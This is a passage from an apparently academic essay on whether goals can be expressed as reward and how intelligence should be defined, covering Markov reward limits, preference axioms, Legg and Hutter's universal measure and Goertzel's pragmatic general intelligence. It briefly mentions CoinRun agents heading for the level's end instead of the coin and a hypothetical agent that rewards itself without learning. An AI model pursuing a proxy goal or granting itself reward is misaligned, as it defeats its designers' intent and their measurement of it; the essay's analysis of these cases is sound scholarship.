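| Left | Right | No | 5.26 |
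| Right | Left | No | 4.74 |

One acceptable policy comes out best and the other worst. Changing the rewards can't make both "same" policies score higher than both "different" ones, because the "same" pair would then need a higher combined value. Each pair has a combined value of 10 here, and the two totals would be equal under any rewards, because each pair uses all four rewards once, with the same weights.

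Some ordinary human goals have this structure. A parent who wants to treat two children alike may not mind whether both get a bicycle or both get a book. A reward that scores each gift separately can't express this goal.

Even a reward that ranks policies correctly may add distinctions the goal lacks. Suppose the agent only has to press left in at least one room. The rewards in the table rank all three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one, but they also give pressing left in both rooms about twice the value of pressing it in one. No Markov reward can give the three acceptable policies equal value and the unacceptable one less. If the three were equal, changing the button pressed in either room alone wouldn't change the value, so changing it in both wouldn't either.

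Reward also doesn't depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise. In another example from Abel and colleagues, an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they always earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies with the same outcomes are equally good. But people in love often care whether their partner would stand by them through a serious illness, even if both stay healthy.

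Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small simulated environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets had no suitable Markov reward. This happened more often as the policies in a set became less alike.

### Giving the reward a memory

The problem with the two rooms disappears if the agent's situation includes the button it pressed last. There are then four situations instead of two, one of which is being in the blue room after pressing left. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it repeats its previous press, and nothing otherwise. The first press has nothing to repeat, so each "same" policy is worth

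0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ... = 9

while each "different" policy is worth 0. This is still a Markov reward, but for a richer description of the situation. It doesn't require the agent itself to remember anything, since an agent that always presses left needs no memory.

*Reward Machines* (2020) gives a more general way of adding memory. A reward machine has a set of internal states, moves between them as the agent acts, and bases the reward on the state it is in. In one example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an office, but if it breaks a decoration on the way, the episode ends with no reward. One limit is that a reward machine can't base rewards on an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a place.

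Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't have this problem, because their environments can base a reward on everything that has happened so far. In the earlier two-button example, one environment rewarded the agent for switching buttons, which required a memory of the previous press.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They define a history as a sequence of observations and actions, and treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories and gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that a person's preferences among gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number, called utility, if and only if they satisfy those axioms.

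- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
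- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that experience.

The first four conditions are already enough for a reward of some kind. Each step can earn the difference between the utility of the history with that step and the utility without it. But calculating this may require a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition makes the latest experience sufficient, because the utility of an experience t followed by a history h is then

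u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The goal of pressing the same button in both rooms breaks the fifth condition. After a left press in the red room, pressing left in the blue room is better than pressing right. Since γ can shrink a difference but never reverse it, left must also be better in the blue room considered on its own. But after a right press in the red room, pressing right in the blue room is better, so by the same reasoning right must be better on its own, which contradicts the first result.

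A dislike of risk can cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to take another 0 or 1. Always taking 1 gives an average total of 1.5, but the total varies between 1 and 2. An agent that dislikes variation enough will take 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the total is always 1. Its best choice depends on what it got before, so here too the reward must depend on earlier outcomes.

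### Torn between a relationship and mathematics

Memory doesn't help with every condition. Suppose the mathematician is offered a post abroad that would give her the best chance of proving her theorem but would probably end her relationship. She is torn between going and staying. Completeness requires her to prefer one option or find them equally good.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question whether goals always meet this condition. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Values such as happiness and justice may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A walk on the beach and breakfast may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. They think completeness rules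 out both possibilities. But someone could prefer the walk to breakfast without having a common unit for them, so completeness alone rules out only incomparability. The five conditions together do imply a common unit, because they allow reward to measure everything the agent cares about.

A small improvement can help show whether the mathematician is merely indifferent. Suppose the university abroad raises its offer by a few hundred pounds a year. If the two options had been exactly equal for her, the extra money would decide the matter, but she would probably still be torn. A defender could reply that she has a preference she hasn't discovered yet. That may be true in some cases, but in others she may still be deciding what a good life would include, as in the deliberation Wiggins described, and then she has no settled preference to discover.

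She could also know exactly what she wants and still break the conditions. Suppose she puts her relationship strictly first and would not risk it at all for any amount of mathematics. Her preferences violate continuity because, although she would like to have both the relationship and the theorem, no gamble between having both and losing the relationship would be exactly as good to her as the relationship alone. Few people are this strict, since even driving to a conference involves some risk to everything else they care about.

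Perhaps, instead, she wants as much mathematics as possible, provided that she can expect her relationship to stay healthy. Suppose she rates her options as follows and needs an expected relationship score of at least 0:

| Option | Mathematics | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in her present job | 1 | 0 |
| Take the post abroad | 3 | −1 |
| Take a year off with her partner | 0 | 1 |

She prefers staying to going abroad, because going abroad breaks her condition. Now suppose she will toss a coin and take the year off if it lands tails. If she stays on heads, her expected scores are 0.5 for mathematics and 0.5 for the relationship. If she goes abroad on heads, they are 1.5 and 0. Both plans meet her condition, but going abroad on heads offers more mathematics, so she now prefers that plan. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same form and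 conclude that such constrained goals don't always fit their account. A defender of the account could say that her goal is at fault, because if the coin lands heads, going abroad will harm the relationship as much as it would have without the coin.

Other ways of describing goals may suit her better. Abel and Ho list several that can express more than Markov reward, including some with constraints or strict priorities. But under the reward hypothesis, a single number is enough to describe a goal.

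Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have also shown that people's choices often violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour someone uses to pursue it, so a person with consistent goals might still make inconsistent choices. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test on people, because their choices are some of the best evidence about their goals.

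### A reward that fits any behaviour

If the reward can depend on the whole history, the opposite problem arises, because an observer can describe any agent that follows a fixed rule as maximising reward perfectly. The observer defines the reward as 1 whenever the agent does what its rule prescribes and 0 otherwise.

The agent that kept visiting the library after the free meals ended earned only 0.10 in meals. If each visit earns 0.01 instead, the same behaviour over 100 days earns the maximum of 1. Similarly, a man who stares at a wall all day maximises his reward if the reward is for staring at the wall. An even easier way to make any behaviour optimal is to set every reward to 0, because all policies then score the same. Abel and colleagues' 2021 definition excludes all-zero rewards by requiring acceptable policies to score strictly higher than the others, but it doesn't exclude a reward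 for following the rule.

This is consistent with their result about goals that no Markov reward can express. A reward for pressing left describes an agent that presses left in both rooms. But if the agent's goal is to press the same button in both, pressing right in both would also achieve it, and we can't tell this from what the agent actually does.

Bowling and colleagues raise a related problem with defining goals by behaviour. If a goal is just a policy, intelligence can only carry out the policy or restate it. They therefore define preferences among histories without reference to any environment, which leaves the agent to work out how to bring about the histories it prefers. This makes it harder to invent a reward after seeing how an agent behaves in one environment. But it doesn't rule out the trivial reward, because an agent's rule may cover every possible history, and a reward for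 following that rule would then fit in every environment.

A better test is whether the description is useful. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 note in which Sutton asks whether a thermostat has a goal. Sutton adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer should think of a system as having a goal when doing so is useful for understanding its behaviour.

The trivial reward fails this test because the observer can't define it without already knowing what the agent will do. For 100 situations with two possible actions each, the observer needs 100 separate facts. A reward for repeating the last press takes one line to state and lets the observer predict what the agent will do in new situations. A reward for a valid proof lets the observer predict that the mathematician will abandon a method that doesn't work and try to repair the proof if a referee finds a mistake.

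### A reward for the theorem itself

A useful description of the mathematician probably has to include the theorem in the reward. It might give her a reward of 1 for proving the theorem and 0.01 for each meal. These numbers don't have to correspond to anything in her brain. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the form of a sentence and preferences to its meaning, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Doubling every reward would leave her preferences unchanged. Physiologists have used electrodes to look for prediction errors in dopamine neurons, but an experimenter could not look for this kind of reward that way.

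Describing a goal as reward is harder if the agent has to receive that reward. Bowling and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, the agent can calculate the reward from its own observations. Two lives in which the mathematician observes and does the same things must then earn the same reward, even if she proves her theorem in one and has only a perfect illusion of proving it in the other. Such a reward can't express the preference of someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine because she wants a real proof. In the second case, the reward comes from a designer who can observe more than the agent. That reward could distinguish the real proof from the illusion, but the mathematician has no such designer, so her reward would be a hypothetical score rather than a signal she receives.

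Describing a goal as reward requires no assumptions about cognitive architecture, such as a separate source of reward in the brain, a subgoaling process or even an explicit representation of the theorem. The mathematician could have adopted her goal to win praise, worked it out from a vague wish to understand numbers, or taken it up as a kind of game, and the same reward would describe her preferences. This avoids Goertzel's objection, but only by giving up the explanation that the subgoal proposal offered, because assigning 1 to a theorem and 0.01 to a meal doesn't imply that either leads to the other.

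## What a general theory of intelligence may assume about its agents

Written out as an argument, Goertzel's one-sentence objection to the subgoal proposal has three premises:

1. A general theory of intelligence should cover every intelligent agent.
2. The proposal assumes that agents have a separate source of reward and a subgoaling process.
3. Some intelligent agents may lack one or both of these.

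If all three are true, a general theory of intelligence should not rest on the proposal.

### Which agents a theory has to cover

Legg and Hutter wanted the broadest possible definition of intelligence, so a definition that fitted only minds built in one particular way would be a poor one by their standard. A theory of how people manage to act intelligently doesn't need to cover other kinds of mind, so it can assume as much about the human brain as the evidence supports.

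A definition of intelligence doesn't have to cover everything that people call intelligent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap's example is the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that was more useful for stating general laws. A similar argument could justify limiting a theory to reward-seekers with subgoals if these agents obeyed important laws that other agents did not. The subgoal proposal is meant only to show that people fit a definition they don't seem to fit.

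For that purpose, only people need to have a separate source of reward and a subgoaling process. A defender could explain differently why another kind of agent fits the definition. The definition would then assume nothing about architecture, and Goertzel's objection would not apply. But the defender would need a new explanation for each new kind of agent, and for some agents there may not be one.

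### Agents that lack the assumed parts

How much the proposal assumes depends on how strictly one reads it. On a loose reading, a source of reward is separate if the agent can't change it at will, and the gradual spread of value in temporal-difference learning counts as subgoaling. Many animals probably meet both conditions. On a stricter reading, the source of reward must work without using the agent's concepts, and the agent must derive its subgoals explicitly and store them in memory. It is doubtful that even people meet these conditions for most of their goals.

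Some agents fail to meet even the loose conditions. AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, has no subgoals. So the most intelligent agent, by the definition the proposal defends, lacks a part that the proposal assumes. The General Problem Solver had subgoals but no reward signal. A language model usually receives no reward after training, yet it can still solve problems.

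Goertzel's objection only requires that some intelligent agents may lack these parts, and a general definition has to allow for agents that nobody has built yet. So the objection doesn't depend on these examples, each of which a defender can discount. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, the General Problem Solver could do very little, and much of the language model's ability may come from past rewards.

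Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, doubts that reward is a good way to understand minds far more intelligent than ours. He suggests that a fixation on reward may be typical of early minds living in material scarcity, and gives the intelligent ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* as an example of a mind that is hard to imagine seeking reward. He also quotes the AI researcher Matt Mahoney, who thinks that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed the human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney thinks that none of them, except perhaps evolution, can be modelled as learning from reward.

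Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and Mahoney's examples will not persuade people who doubt that the internet is an intelligent agent. If reward is the wrong concept for such minds, the problem affects not only the subgoal proposal but any definition of intelligence based on reward, whatever it assumes about architecture.

### Putting the reward source inside the agent

The proposal also makes Legg and Hutter's measure unsuitable for comparing agents, because it moves the source of reward into the agent's brain. This problem would remain even if every intelligent agent had the parts the proposal assumes.

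Suppose first that the theory treats the reward source in each agent's brain as part of that agent's environment. Agents with different reward sources then take different tests. For example, Anna and Beth each attempt ten mathematical problems. Anna's brain gives her a reward of 0.1 for every answer she writes down, while Beth's gives her 0.1 only for answers that match those in the back of the book. Anna writes ten wrong answers and earns a total of 1. Beth gets nine right but earns only 0.9, because her reward source is stricter.

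The weights also make the comparison unfair. If Beth's reward source takes 20 more bits to describe than Anna's, each environment that contains it gets only about a millionth of the weight it would get with Anna's source, so Beth could never score as high. A tester could fix this by giving both students the same reward source, or by trying each of them with every possible source, but then the score would depend on the tester's rewards instead of the ones in the students' own brains.

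If the theory instead treated the reward source as part of the agent, an agent could give itself the maximum reward forever, as Legg and Hutter recognised. In the earlier example with two buttons, the learner scored 0.281. An agent that gave itself rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, whichever button it pressed, would receive a total reward of 1 in both environments and score 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.3125. This is the highest possible score, and the agent would not have to learn anything to reach it.

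A defender could point out that people can't control their internal reward source, so they can't reward themselves like this. That may be true, but the measure would then need a rule about which parts of an agent may issue reward. Such a rule would be an assumption about cognitive architecture, the kind of assumption Goertzel wants to keep out of the definition.

### Scoring goals instead of rewards

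Goertzel's own solution is to make goals part of the measure. Goertzel called the version he proposed in 2010 pragmatic general intelligence. A goal here is a function that takes a stretch of interaction between an agent and its environment and returns a score. The goal of proving a theorem might give 1 to any stretch that contains a valid proof and 0 to any other. In the notation of his 2021 review, with slight changes, Goertzel defines the pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π as

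Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T. The weight of the environment is ν(μ), and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length and 0 if it doesn't, so that nobody judges work on a hard theorem after one afternoon. V is the score that the agent can expect for the goal during that period.

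Suppose there are two environments, a university and a farm, and two kinds of goal, proofs and practical tasks. At the university, proofs have a weight of 0.8 and practical tasks 0.2. On the farm, proofs have a weight of 0.1 and practical tasks 0.9. A mathematician scores 0.9 on proofs and 0.3 on practical tasks, while a farmer scores 0.1 and 0.9.

| Agent | Score at the university | Score on the farm | Total if the university counts for 0.6 and the farm for 0.4 | Total if the university counts for 0.2 and the farm for 0.8 |
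|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.612 | 0.444 |
| Farmer | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.484 | 0.708 |

Which agent is more intelligent depends on how much weight each environment gets. Goertzel and colleagues consider this an advantage because people and practical AI systems are adapted to particular surroundings. If the weights for environments and goals both follow Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity, the formula reduces to universal intelligence. With other weights, the sum may not be finite.

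However, somebody has to choose the weights, and the chapter leaves open which ones would suit everyday human life. It suggests giving more weight to situations that members of a society can easily communicate to each other by talking, drawing or demonstrating. This would favour goals that people can explain to each other, and might disadvantage someone with an unusual idea of love. But it is an assumption about the agents' world, not about how their minds work.

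The formula requires a little more of agents than Legg and Hutter's does, because an agent has to work out from its other observations what the symbol for each goal stands for. This takes much less than understanding a language, but more than responding to a single number.

### Reward as a test instrument

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, like Legg and Hutter's, is still far from real life, since no real agent tries out thousands of environments and most spend their time on things other than earning external rewards. They therefore suggest treating the formula as a hypothetical question about how well an agent would do if it were pursuing a given goal, in a given environment, to gain reward. On this reading, the agent need not seek reward in ordinary life.

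To estimate the answer, an observer watches how the agent ordinarily behaves, builds a model of it, and works out how the model would perform on the tests. In the formal version, the observer is also a program, the one that best predicts this agent and others like it. The chapter calls this the opposite of an IQ test, because it estimates a formal score from what someone has achieved in life instead of using the score to predict those achievements.

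Legg and Hutter could treat reward in the same way. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes their measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by complexity. Just as an eye test doesn't imply that people spend their lives reading letters off a chart, a test based on reward doesn't imply that the woman who wants true love is really after reward.

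If reward is only a tool for testing agents, Goertzel's original complaint does not count against the universal measure, and nobody needs the subgoal proposal to answer it. His formula may still be better for other reasons, such as its more realistic weights.

### Agents that ignore the test

A test of ability only works if the subject tries to do well. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) use a version of the universal measure that allows negative rewards, or punishments. Every environment then has a mirror image with rewards and punishments swapped. They prove that one can choose a reference computer on which each environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, so that both have the same weight. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other, and its overall score is exactly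 0.

In the two-button example, the agent that always presses left gets a total reward of 1 where pressing left is rewarded, and −1 in the mirror image, where pressing left is punished by the same amounts. Each environment has a weight of 1/4, so the agent's score for the pair is 0. The learner also gets 1 where left is rewarded. In the mirror image, it is punished for its first press, so it starts to alternate and loses only 2/3 in total. Its score for the pair is 1/4 × (1 − 2/3), or about 0.083.

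A mathematician who kept working on her theorem whatever the test rewarded would score 0, the same as a rock. An agent that sought punishments as skilfully as another sought rewards would get the other agent's score with a minus sign. Alexander and Hutter recognise that averaging performance like this may conflict with some everyday uses of "intelligent", and they consider ignoring the minus sign. That would give the punishment-seeker credit for its skill, but the mathematician would still score 0.

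Goertzel's "what if" question seems to help the mathematician, because it concerns how she would do if she were trying. But an accurate model of her would ignore the test just as she does. To find out what she could do if she tried, the observer has to change the model's goal and keep everything else the same. This is easy with the General Problem Solver, which stores its goal separately from its operators. It is harder with the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun, because a single network produces both their skill at jumping and their tendency to head for the end of the level. So when an agent ignores the test, treating reward as a test instrument still assumes an architecture in which an observer can separate what the agent can do from what it wants.

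With people, a tester can often get around this by offering money, but only because most people want money for something. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with no objective at all might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but reply that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. That is a fair answer for an agent that does nothing, but a poor one for the mathematician, because other people can check her theorem and use it.

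If a system has no explicit goals and its environment has no obvious ones, Goertzel and colleagues similarly see no clear way to define its intelligence except by comparing it with theoretical systems that do have goals.

### Reward and the common model

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as it can, it might need to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand the tides and persuade people to help. A simple reward in a complicated world could therefore produce a wide range of abilities.

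This hypothesis leaves open how the agent works, so it largely avoids Goertzel's objection. It explains abilities better than it explains goals. A pebble collector might become good at geometry because geometry helped it pack its pebbles, but that would not make it want an elegant proof for its own sake. Silver and colleagues also don't guarantee that agents will learn such abilities from reward in a reasonable time, which matters a good deal for the mathematician, who has ten years to spend on her theorem.

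*The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) takes the opposite approach and commits to a particular architecture. Sutton looks for a model that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience could share, with nothing specific to one organism or one kind of world. The agent has four internal parts, which interpret observations, choose actions, estimate value and predict what actions will lead to. Sutton defends this architecture by pointing out that several fields have arrived at much the same parts under different names. Reward comes from outside the agent, and none of the four parts is a subgoaling process. A theory can therefore assume a fair amount about its agents without assuming the subgoaling process that the subgoal proposal needs.

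### Scarcity and self-formation

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition doesn't directly assume a reward source or a subgoaling process. If he is right that a mind in these conditions will derive new goals, subgoaling follows from the theory and doesn't have to be assumed.

Legg and Hutter think that mentioning limited resources in a definition of intelligence is either superfluous or wrong. If resources are always limited, saying so adds nothing to the definition. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

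Wang could accept the point about the rat, since his definition doesn't rank agents by how little they use. The point is a stronger objection to a second measure of Goertzel's, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which divides an agent's achievements by the resources it uses. If a person scores 0.8 and uses 100 units of resources, her efficiency is 0.008. A simple device that scores 0.01 and uses 0.1 units has an efficiency of 0.1, more than 12 times as high. The powerful machines are a harder case for Wang, because his definition would exclude any that no longer faced scarcity. That is a serious drawback, and a theory could explain why limited minds make subgoals without making scarcity part of the definition.

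In *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2017), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas go further than Wang and object to defining intelligence as an agent's competence at a problem or goal specified in advance. They see intelligence as a process of self-organisation in which the agent, its goals and its way of making sense of the world take shape together. This view fits the woman who learned through her relationships what she meant by a good one. At 20, she did not yet have the goal by which she would later judge them, so no one could have tested how well she was achieving it.

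In his 2021 review, Goertzel praises Weinbaum's account and accepts that no single number can capture intelligence as a whole. He thinks researchers can still measure parts of it, including skill at achieving goals, and that real minds should not be understood as maximising a single quantity. This seems a reasonable compromise, because open-ended intelligence by itself gives no way to tell which of two agents is more intelligent. It does worst on Carnap's criterion of exactness, where Legg and Hutter's formula does best.

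Chen looks for a definition of intelligence that can compare people with AI systems, and settles on the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. But benefiting requires a standard of what is good for the agent. If the mathematician correctly predicts that her theorem will take ten years and mean giving up a better-paid job, whether she benefits from starting anyway depends on what she wants. So the definition still needs a theory of goals or rewards, even though it centres on prediction.

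### Whether a useful theory can stay neutral

Definitions of intelligence that assume very little about agents tend to give engineers little help in building agents. Goertzel and colleagues criticize highly general models of intelligence, including Hutter's, for this. Goertzel illustrates the problem with a version of AIXI that could in principle run on a computer. At every step, it searches through all programs up to a certain length and running time, which would take far too long in practice. A practical design has to replace this search with shortcuts that work well for particular goals and environments. Goertzel and Monroe argue that any intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and environments it developed in.

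Goertzel makes many architectural assumptions of his own. In the chapter where he rejects the subgoal proposal, he also gives his formal agent a workspace and separate memories for procedures, facts, episodes, attention and goals. CogPrime, his AI design, routinely derives subgoals. But none of this appears in the formula for pragmatic general intelligence. He accepts subgoaling as a way to build an intelligent system but objects to making it part of the definition of intelligence.

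In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) first defines general intelligence without assuming any particular mechanism, then looks for properties that any system would need to meet that definition, and identifies 23 candidates. A property qualifies only if a system without it would fail across some significant range of tasks. Bakshi insists on this partly because human intelligence is the only general intelligence available to study, which makes it easy to mistake a human peculiarity for a universal requirement.

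Subgoaling might pass this test for agents with limited resources. Suppose reaching a goal takes 100 steps, with two choices at each step. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible routes, far too many to search. If the agent knows nine waypoints that divide the route into ten stretches of ten steps, it has to consider only 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 short routes. The agent still has to find good waypoints, which can be the hardest part, and some problems may not divide so neatly. But waypoints reduce the search so much that capable agents with limited resources will probably break up long problems in a similar way.

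A general theory could therefore include subgoaling as a result about limited agents without building it into the definition of intelligence. This would support only half of the proposal, though. Subgoals save as much searching when the agent wants to prove a theorem for its own sake as when it wants food, so the calculation gives no reason to think that proving the theorem is itself a subgoal of something more basic.
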